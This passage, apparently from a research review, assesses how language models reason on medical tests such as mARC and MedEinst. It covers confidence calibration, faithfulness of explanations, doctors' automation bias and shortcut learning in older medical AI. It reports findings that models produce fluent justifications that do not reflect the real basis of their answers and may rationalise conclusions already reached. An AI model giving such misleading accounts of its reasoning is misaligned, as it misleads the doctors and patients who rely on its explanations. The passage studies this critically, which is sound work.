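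Training a model to reason does not always help, though. In the Ministral family, the reasoning versions did worse than the ordinary ones on almost every test in the collection, sometimes by a lot, and Warner and colleagues could not tell why.

Longer reasoning can also be a sign that an answer is wrong. Moëll and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and suggested that the model might sometimes be rationalising a conclusion it had already reached. The model got 93 of 100 cases right, so this finding rests on only seven errors, but Warner and colleagues saw the same pattern across many models. They think hard questions cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answers. The gpt-oss results fit this explanation, because if length itself caused errors, the high setting should have lowered scores.

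### Measuring confidence by agreement

Both mARC studies estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it answers. They take the share of a model's 15 runs on a question that give the most common answer. If 12 of the 15 runs choose the CT scan, the model's confidence in the scan is 12/15, or 0.8, however certain or tentative the wording of its replies. (They also use a second measure, based on how widely the answers spread across the options.)

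The Brier score then compares confidence with results. For each question, it takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A right answer given with 0.8 confidence adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a wrong answer with the same confidence adds 0.8² = 0.64. The table shows three invented models, each answering four questions.

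| Model | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

Model A is overconfident because its confidence is always 0.8 but it is right only half the time. Model B is no more accurate, but its agreement is low on the questions it gets wrong, which is a useful warning.

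In the first study, all the leading models were overconfident on mARC, and the smaller ones were worse. The models had much better accuracy and Brier scores on 254 ordinary clinical questions from another benchmark. This is worrying because the models were less reliable on the unusual cases, but their confidence did not fall correspondingly.

Shidara and colleagues found better calibration in the newer reasoning models, although some overconfidence remained, especially in the smaller ones. This may not mean that the newer models are better at lowering their confidence when they are wrong. Model C in the table is as confident as model A on every question, including the one it gets wrong, but its Brier score is much lower because it is right more often. The newer models are also more accurate, which could explain some of the improvement Shidara and colleagues found.

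Agreement can also overstate confidence, because the 15 runs differed only in the patient's age. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes second would give the same answer 15 times, and its confidence would be rated too high. Warner and colleagues checked for this problem by shuffling the options. Grok 4's scores on mARC varied by 11 percentage points between runs when the order changed and by 2 points when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5 and 3 points, so the order mattered much less. Shuffling the options in each of the 15 runs would give a fairer estimate of confidence.

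### The questions that most doctors missed

On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five doctors gave the wrong answer. The doctors' accuracy on these 20 was 36 per cent, compared with 73 per cent on the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 was confidently right on 11 of the 20, meaning right in at least 11 of its 15 runs, and confidently wrong on 5. The five best models were each confidently right on 55 to 70 per cent of these 20 questions. Shidara and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning models may be less susceptible than people to the Einstellung effect.

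This comparison favours the models. If we pick the questions on which one group did worst, almost any other group will look better on them. A fair comparison would also check how the doctors did on the questions the models missed.

These 20 questions were also probably not especially misleading for doctors. Suppose all 100 questions were equally hard, and each doctor had a 66 per cent chance of answering any one correctly. Chance alone would then produce about 22 questions missed by at least three of the five doctors, and about 5 missed by at least four. The actual numbers were 20 and 3. If the doctors had been drawn to the same familiar answers, they should have missed the same questions more often than expected by chance.

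DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. It scored 51 per cent on these questions and 52 per cent on the whole test, so these questions were no harder for it than average.

Some evidence suggests that the doctors did overlook decisive facts. Kim and colleagues examined the nine questions that DeepSeek-R1 confidently got right and most doctors got wrong. They judged that the model had taken account of the conditions stated in the question and that most of the doctors had not. But they had selected questions on which the model did better than most doctors, and the doctors, who had an average of 72 seconds per question, may simply have misread some of them.

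The water-jar and chess experiments leave little doubt that practised solutions can mislead people, including experts, and doctors are probably no exception. mARC alone cannot show how often doctors are misled this way, because measuring that would require paired cases.

### Why MedEinst gives a different result

mARC and MedEinst rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 differently on abandoning a familiar answer. On mARC, Gemini's score did not differ significantly from the doctors' average, while DeepSeek-R1 did clearly worse than the doctors. On MedEinst, Gemini repeated the old diagnosis in 61 per cent of the pairs whose control case it had got right, one of the highest trap rates in the study. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower trap rate, 46 per cent. It also found the new diagnosis more often after getting the control right, in 27 per cent of pairs against Gemini's 20 per cent.

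The option to get more information, which some mARC questions offer and MedEinst does not, probably explains part of the conflict. If that option were correct every time it appeared, someone who always chose it and guessed on the other 47 questions would score about 62 per cent. The score will be lower if the option is sometimes wrong, but a model that has become more cautious could still gain many points without using the decisive facts. Shidara and colleagues report that the top models often recognised when a case lacked information.

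Greater caution cannot explain everything, because neither the question about the injured boy nor the one about the man on the space station offers a way to defer. mARC has no control cases to show whether a model asks for more information out of habit.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models had seen the questions. Kim and colleagues put the whole test online by February 2025, and the follow-up included models released months later. There is no direct evidence that any of them trained on it, and Claude Opus 4.1 still got a quarter of the answers wrong. But models do seem to score higher on public tests than on new questions. Mercor, a company that supplies training and test data to AI developers, wrote 200 questions to extend a public test of medical reasoning over text and images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5 per cent on the public version and 64.7 per cent on Mercor's, and Claude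 Opus 5 scored 79.8 and 64.1 per cent. Mercor's questions may just be harder, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that new questions are needed. But if familiarity had raised Claude Opus 4.1's mARC score by a similar amount, its score without that advantage would be below the doctors' average.

The small number of doctors matters less here. Five people, most of them internists, answered questions on subjects that included eye disease, obstetrics and neurosurgery, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' effort may have varied. A larger and better-matched group might well score higher, which would weaken the claim that models have caught up with doctors. It would not change the rise from 52 to 75 per cent, which is a difference between models on the same questions, or the MedEinst results, which involve no comparison with doctors.

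Mistakes in the mARC answer key are also unlikely to be the main reason. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have left the models undecided, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was confidently right or confidently wrong on 17 of the 20 questions that most doctors missed. This argument is reasonable for ambiguous questions but not for wrong keys, because a good model would miss a wrongly keyed question every time. The questions most likely to have wrong keys are the eight that both DeepSeek-R1 and most doctors missed. Kim and colleagues reread these and found no systematic flaws, though doctors who had not written the test would be better judges. Even if all eight keys were wrong, correcting them would add at most eight points to any model's score.

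The MedEinst answer key is a bigger problem. The replaced finding may not settle the diagnosis, so some of Gemini's "traps" could be defensible diagnoses.

The most convincing explanation is that the two tests require different kinds of reasoning. On mARC, the decisive fact often makes the familiar answer impossible. A model that writes out its reasoning has a good chance of detecting the contradiction, which is enough to rule that answer out. On MedEinst, the model has to estimate how much a previous blood clot should shift the odds between two diseases when most of the symptoms are unchanged. Longer reasoning may not help if the model gives the clot too little weight at every step. GPT-5's errors fit this explanation, since it mentioned the decisive fact in most of them.

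The mARC cases also include details, such as a patient with no brain or a man born on a space station, that make it obvious the question has a catch, and developers have had years of famous trick questions to train their models on. A previous clot is ordinary in a medical history, so it doesn't signal a catch in the same way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly with ordinary facts in the drug-rule test by Hou and colleagues, where it was usually wrong when a rule did not apply. A strict rule with a written threshold should suit a reasoning model, so the difference between logic and weighing cannot be the whole explanation. The strangeness of the mARC cases may matter just as much.

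Results from other medical tests are also mixed. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau (2026) used three benchmarks to test 77 models' reasoning, susceptibility to cognitive biases and awareness of their own limits. Larger models did better than small ones but still had clear limitations.

A study could settle the conflict by giving the same models both kinds of fact in otherwise similar cases. The man with sudden chest pain, for example, could have a previous clot in one version and a scan that rules out a collapsed lung in another. If reasoning models handled the scan well and the clot badly, the problem would lie in how they weigh evidence. If they missed both, their success on mARC would probably depend on its unusual patients.

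Nobody appears to have published mARC results for any model released since mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The newest proprietary models that Warner and colleagues tested on it are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both from late 2025. Testing the latest models would be easy because the questions and code are free to download. However, a high score will mean less the longer the answers have been online.

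## Why the wrong advice sounds certain, and who catches it

A model's advice usually comes with a fluent explanation, which can read much the same whether or not the model used the decisive fact. Lingshu-32B, for example, cited a patient's kidney result and then gave advice that contradicted it.

A language model writes an explanation, like all its text, by producing likely words. If the answer comes first, the likeliest explanation is an argument for that answer, and medical writing contains many arguments for ordering a head CT. If the explanation comes first, it can change the answer, but the model may already be biased towards one option and generate an explanation that supports it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real basis for the answer, and plausible if it merely sounds convincing.

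### Deleting the facts a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested the faithfulness of six models' explanations on 150 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts behind it, usually five. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as a real cause of the original answer.

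faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer ÷ all cited concepts

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and chose the matching option, a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting either the jaw and palate findings or the mother's history of drug and alcohol exposure did not. The model had also listed DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency as reasons, and deleting each of these changed the answer too. The score was therefore 0.6, because three of the five deletions changed the answer. However, the last two reasons are the model's own conclusions and the printed description of the baby mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

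Overall, only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. Explanations of right answers looked less faithful than explanations of wrong ones, with average scores of 0.212 and 0.398. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach a right answer by a shortcut and then produce a plausible justification for it.

There could also be a more ordinary explanation. A typical case contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who used all of them would keep the diagnosis after losing any one. The pregnant woman with preeclampsia would still have it if her notes left out the headache. The score measures whether the answer depends on each fact alone, so it can miss facts that the model used. Right answers probably come more often from typical cases like hers.

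Chance could also produce this result. Suppose a model gives one answer to a hard question in 60 per cent of runs and another in 40 per cent. Any two runs will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if nobody deletes anything. On an easy question that it answers the same way in 98 per cent of runs, two runs will disagree only about 4 per cent of the time. Models tend to be less consistent on the questions they get wrong, so random variation alone would raise the score for wrong answers. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on questions that models answered more consistently, as this explanation predicts. They asked each question ten times without changes, so they could have estimated how much of the score is noise and corrected for it, but they report no such correction.

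The deletion test would be more informative on altered cases, where the decisive fact is often the only one that points away from the default answer.

The lists of reasons also varied a good deal. Bolla and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of concepts they shared by the total number of distinct concepts across the two. Two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 0.11. Repeated runs of the same model averaged between 0.03 and 0.14, although four of the six models gave the same answer in more than 90 per cent of runs. Some of the variation may only be in wording, since "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" could count as two concepts.

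Different models also gave the same answers while citing different reasons. MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same answer 94 per cent of the time, but the overlap between the concepts they cited was only 0.09. A second model is therefore a weak check, particularly when a case looks familiar, because both models may have learned the same stereotype.

Asking the same model again is no safer. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave consistent diagnoses across rewordings of 52 cases. But when Subedi added irrelevant details to ten of the cases, such as a hobby of collecting teacups, GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in three and Gemini in four. Ten cases, each run once, are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a very consistent model can still respond to irrelevant details.

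### Asking what would change the answer

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi also asked models directly which facts mattered. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different, specified option correct, then rewrite the case and answer it again.

In one question, a 50 kg man with a suspected pulmonary embolism needs a first dose of heparin, a blood thinner. The dose is the volume the drug spreads through (60 mL per kilogram of body weight) multiplied by the target concentration (0.5 units per mL), so he needs 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. The researchers asked MedGemma to change the question so that 3,000 units would be correct. It correctly changed his weight to 100 kg, since 60 × 100 × 0.5 = 3,000. A doctor would find this kind of answer useful because it identifies the fact to check before giving the drug.

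Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. MedGemma succeeded 63 per cent of the time and the other five models between 10 and 25 per cent. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82 per cent of the original questions correctly but produced a valid change for only 10 per cent of them. In the most common failure, which occurred in 385 attempts, the model made a change and then gave the same answer as before. For example, GPT-4o-mini tried to change the expected biopsy result of a man with an inflamed bowel by changing the patient's sex to female.

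The task itself may have caused some of these failures. The researchers always asked for the first option that differed from the model's original answer, whether or not a small change could make that option correct. One option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be right only for a patient weighing 1 kg. The researchers used language models to assess whether each change was realistic, and no clinician checked the assessments.

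Some of the 385 unchanged answers could also be examples of the failure that paired cases test for, with the model altering a case enough to require a new answer but still giving the original one. Doctors could check by reading the rewritten cases and deciding which ones required a new answer.

### Stated confidence

A model can also state how sure it is, which would help if its confidence dropped for patients whose cases only look familiar. Kim and colleagues found little sign of such a drop on mARC, where the leading models were overconfident.

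Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues argued in Nature Communications in 2025 that language models lack metacognition, the awareness of what one knows and does not know, which reliable medical reasoning requires. According to Warner and colleagues, the Griot team's test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions. It adds ambiguous, unanswerable and fictional questions to ordinary ones from MedQA, and every question includes the options "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer".

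*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and the more capable GPT-5.5.

| | GPT-4.1 nano (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 56.4 | 84.9 |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| Missing right answers recognised | 19.1 | 67.8 |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9 | 56.2 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 58 | 82 |

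In the last row, 50 per cent would mean that confidence did not indicate which answers were right. GPT-5.5's confidence was informative, so the claim that models lack metacognition now looks too strong. But the model still failed to recognise 44 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong. Models' habit of avoiding "None of the above", which also lowered scores on the altered exam questions, may explain part of the difficulty with missing answers.

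*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) found that one model was too cautious on average, choosing the right diagnosis 93.5 per cent of the time but reporting an average confidence of 78.4 per cent. A right answer had an 88 per cent chance of being given higher confidence than a wrong one. The paper also found that stronger GPT models were not always better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, so a high exam score does not guarantee useful confidence figures.

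Averages like these could still hide overconfidence about patients who resemble familiar cases. A tester could check for this by comparing a model's confidence on a control case with its confidence when it wrongly repeats the same answer on the altered case. If the two are equally high, a doctor can't use the model's confidence to spot the error.

### The alternatives a model leaves out

A doctor can sometimes catch a wrong diagnosis because the right one appears further down the model's list. If the model lists a collapsed lung as the probable cause of the man's chest pain and a clot as a possible one, his doctor can order imaging that looks for both, and the wrong ranking may do little harm. If the model lists only the collapsed lung, the doctor has to think of the clot without prompting.

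Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, revealing each case in stages, as a doctor might learn about a patient. The models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions to consider before test results arrive, where failure rates often exceeded 80 per cent.

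That figure overstates how poor the lists were. The evaluators matched each reply to a fixed set of options and counted it as a failure if even one diagnosis was missing or extra. On the study's measure of average accuracy, the lists scored only about 21 percentage points lower than the final diagnoses.

The study's overall score also suggests that many of the failed lists were partly right. The score is the area of a five-sided shape that plots accuracy on five kinds of question, with 1 as a perfect score. A model with 20 per cent on the lists and full marks on everything else would score 0.68, yet Grok 4 scored 0.78. The accuracy figures must therefore include some credit for incomplete lists.

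Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. Their failure rates don't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diagnoses or too few. They also left optional reasoning settings off and tested no doctors for comparison. Still, listing possible diagnoses was generally the weakest stage, even for the newer models. A system that usually gets the final diagnosis right may therefore be less useful early on, when a doctor most needs to hear about other possibilities.

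### How readers respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

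| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion (%) | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and gave a rating rather than a written argument, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. But the first ten suggestions resemble ordinary use, because doctors also come to trust a model that is usually right about familiar patients. That trust could make them less likely to notice when it misjudges an unusual one.

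In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of the same problem with ChatGPT-4o and recruited doctors in Pakistan. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, 44 doctors worked through six cases and could consult the model's suggestions if they wished. All had received 20 hours of training in how to use AI and spot its errors. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. AI-Rx reports that the training did not prevent automation bias.

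Most doctors would expect a system they chose to use to make errors in far fewer than half of its suggestions. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than a default answer, which usually fits most of the patient's findings.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A well-written rationale that does not reflect how the AI reached its answer could easily have that effect.

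People also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial with 1,298 participants, people using a language model did worse on ten medical scenarios than the model did alone. Together, these results make it unlikely that people simply do whatever a model recommends, though neither shows how often they follow wrong advice. They may have trouble telling which advice to follow.

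### Errors that reach patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some reassuring evidence from real clinics. In its randomised trial, a classifier could hardly distinguish doctors' notes on consultations with the chatbot's help from notes on consultations without it. The researchers interpret this as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But if most of the chatbot's content was ordinary and correct, doctors who relied on it might have written much the same notes as those who did not. The comparison also does not show what the doctors would have done with wrong advice.

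None of these trials documents a patient who came to harm because a model answered the familiar case. The study of NHS medication reviews comes closer because the model gave unsafe advice about real patients, but the study measured the quality of that advice, not what happened to patients who followed it.

This kind of harm would also be hard to recognise in an incident report. Investigators would need the exact prompt and reply, and would have to run the case several times with and without the decisive fact to see whether that fact affected the reply.

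Tests built to trap models cannot give the rate of such errors in practice, because they deliberately include cases likely to cause them. A rough estimate would need three figures:

rate of wrong advice followed = share of patients with a decisive fact × chance that the model misses it × chance that the reader follows the advice

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 patients have a fact that makes the default answer wrong. If the model misses it in 40 per cent of them and readers follow half of the resulting advice, 4 patients in 1,000 will receive the wrong care. If 200 in 1,000 have such a fact, 40 will receive the wrong care at the same rates. Tests such as MedEinst estimate only the chance that a model misses the fact, and only for the cases they selected. Doctors could estimate the share of patients who have such a fact, without using AI, by reading a random sample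 of ordinary records and counting those where the standard advice would have been wrong.

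## The same weakness in image readers and risk scores

Medical prediction models made similar mistakes decades before doctors could consult a chatbot. Many of these models were simpler than a language model, so researchers could often identify the exact feature that caused the mistake.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

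The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the project's purpose was to predict risk before admission, and asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they do not go to hospital.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 20 per cent die without it, while the average for all pneumonia patients is 11 per cent. The model learns the 5 per cent figure. A doctor who uses it to decide whom to send home will think asthmatics are safer than average and, by sending them home, will expose them to the 20 per cent risk.

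An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect this error because the test patients come from the same hospitals. The asthmatics among them also received intensive care, so a prediction of low risk is usually right. Correcting the rule could lower the model's score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They knew ways to correct the asthma pattern in the networks, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example,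 if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might advise against admitting them.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable kind of model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

risk score = constant + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Doctors can look at a graph of each contribution and remove any that would be dangerous. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same records. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As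 Health Care*, the team realised that the problem went beyond asthma only when it saw this model.

In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive. The model predicts this correctly. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to decide on that care.

Unlike the language models in the drug-rule test, which often gave a patient's details too little weight, the pneumonia models gave asthma plenty of weight, but in the wrong direction. They could not correct this because none of the 46 features in the records showed whether a patient had been in intensive care.

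### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained to find 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is the usual treatment. The network had partly learned to recognise patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated.

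To measure the effect, the radiologist recorded which test images showed a drain. About 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive results were correct 90 per cent of the time when there was a drain and 60 per cent when there was not. Patients without a drain are untreated, so they are the ones in danger and the only ones for whom the diagnosis would be new information.

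These figures are not exact. If all three AUCs used the same comparison images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91. The labels were also imperfect, since a program extracted them from radiologists' written reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. In some of those images the lung may already have re-expanded, leaving the drain as the best clue to the label.

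The dependence on drains is well supported, though. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two collections of X-rays that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when the image showed a drain. This was true for both men and women, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Let y be the diagnosis and s the shortcut feature, and let P(y | s) be the probability of the diagnosis once s is known. A shortcut fails when both of these lines are true:

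- In training: P(y | s) ≠ P(y)
- In use: P(y | s) = P(y)

In the training images, patients with a drain are much more likely to have a collapsed lung than patients without one. Emergency patients who have not yet been treated never have a drain, so its absence gives no information about their lungs, but the model still treats it as a sign of a healthy lung.

Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is used on. If x is everything the model receives about a patient, there is a shift whenever the combinations of x and y are not equally common in both settings:

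P_use(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y)

Many shifts do no harm. A new hospital may have older patients, for example, without changing what a collapsed lung looks like. A shift is dangerous when it breaks a link the model relies on. In the pneumonia example, the link would reverse, because asthmatics sent home would be at higher risk than other patients.

The table shows a hypothetical detector that relies heavily on drains. It reads 1,000 X-rays from a hospital archive and 1,000 from untreated emergency patients, and 100 in each set show a collapsed lung.

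| Type of X-ray | Archive: number | Archive: correct | Emergency: number | Emergency: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, with drain | 80 | 78 | 0 | – |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 5 | 100 | 25 |
| No collapsed lung | 900 | 870 | 900 | 870 |
| All | 1,000 | 953 (95%) | 1,000 | 895 (90%) |

Accuracy falls only from 95 to 90 per cent, but the detector finds just 25 of the 100 collapsed lungs, down from 83. A program that never reported a collapsed lung would also be 90 per cent accurate. The detector had the same weakness in the archive, where it found only 5 of the 20 collapsed lungs without a drain, but this group was too small to affect the average much.

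An average can hide a weak subgroup even when there is no shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture detector with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1 per cent of the 643 fractures in the test, but only 90.0 per cent of the 38 subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to need help with.

Someone has to suspect that such a subgroup exists before they can find it. Checking results by age or sex would not have revealed the drains directly, because the collection had no label for them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that audits in general miss differences between images that nobody entered in the clinical records. The problem persists in newer systems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* reports that models combining images and text can fail badly on particular diagnoses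 while their average accuracy looks good.

### Covid-19 and the hospital an X-ray came from

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that AI could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) trained similar models to find out what the models had learned.

Like the earlier teams, DeGrave and colleagues took their Covid-19 images and their other images from different places. The 408 Covid-19 images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 others came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, so perfectly separated Covid-19 patients from the rest. One of the researchers, quoted by their computer science school (Allen School, 2021), calls this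 "worst-case confounding". The team also built a second collection with images from only one region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each collection and tested them on both. The models had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own collection, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60 per cent in the other.

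The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 in it. They made this check because scientific papers tend to print striking examples. The Covid-19 images in the first collection may therefore have shown clearer signs of disease, and that alone could have caused the gap.

They then tested one suspected shortcut, the letter that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The style of this marker differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between a Covid-19 image and a negative one. For the negative image, the model's estimated probability of Covid-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. For the Covid-19 image, the odds fell by a factor of nearly 280, though the estimated probability was still about 99 per cent. Swapping random patches of the same size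 had significantly less effect.

This experiment resembles a paired case in reverse, because only an irrelevant detail changed and the answer should have stayed the same. The published example has only two images, so it shows that a marker can have a very large effect but not how often this happens.

Testing a model at another hospital does not expose every shortcut, because some work there too. The models' dependence on patient positioning carried over between the two collections, so even the AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate their performance. The choice of images also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

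These detectors probably did little direct harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely to be "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score by relying on different features. Suppose every collapsed lung in an archive is clearly visible and has a chest drain. A model that detects the edge of the lung and a model that detects the drain will both get full marks, but only the first will work on untreated patients. A hospital can't tell from the test results which one it has bought.

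D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test cases like the training cases. These models may behave differently after a distribution shift, and the procedure does not favour the ones that will still do well.

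Researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used to start the final stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test of 3,712 photographs, and the smaller sample probably does not fully explain the difference. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

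The effect was larger with ordinary photographs. Fifty versions of an image model averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on a standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The medical evidence is weaker. When the team compared ten versions of a skin-disease model across skin types, most of the extra variation could have been due to chance.

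Underspecification does not explain the asthma error, because asthma did predict survival in the records, and any accurate model trained on them would tend to learn that pattern. With underspecification, whether a model learns a harmful shortcut can depend on chance. This is one reason DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models rather than one, as Physics World reported in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*.

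Language models with equal exam marks can also score differently once the questions change, as two did on the altered licensing questions. Those two came from different developers, so the difference could have many causes.

### Answering image questions without the image

Many chatbots now accept images as well as text, and they can use shortcuts in either. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* by removing the images from medical exam questions. On 743 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5's score fell from 81 to 68 per cent. On 1,141 questions from the journal JAMA, it fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Many of the JAMA questions can evidently be answered from the text, so a high mark on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

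The researchers then selected 175 of the New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In a separate test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. The table shows the percentage of right answers in each test.

| Model | 175 questions: with image | 175 questions: no image | 40 questions: original image | 40 questions: replaced image |
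|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
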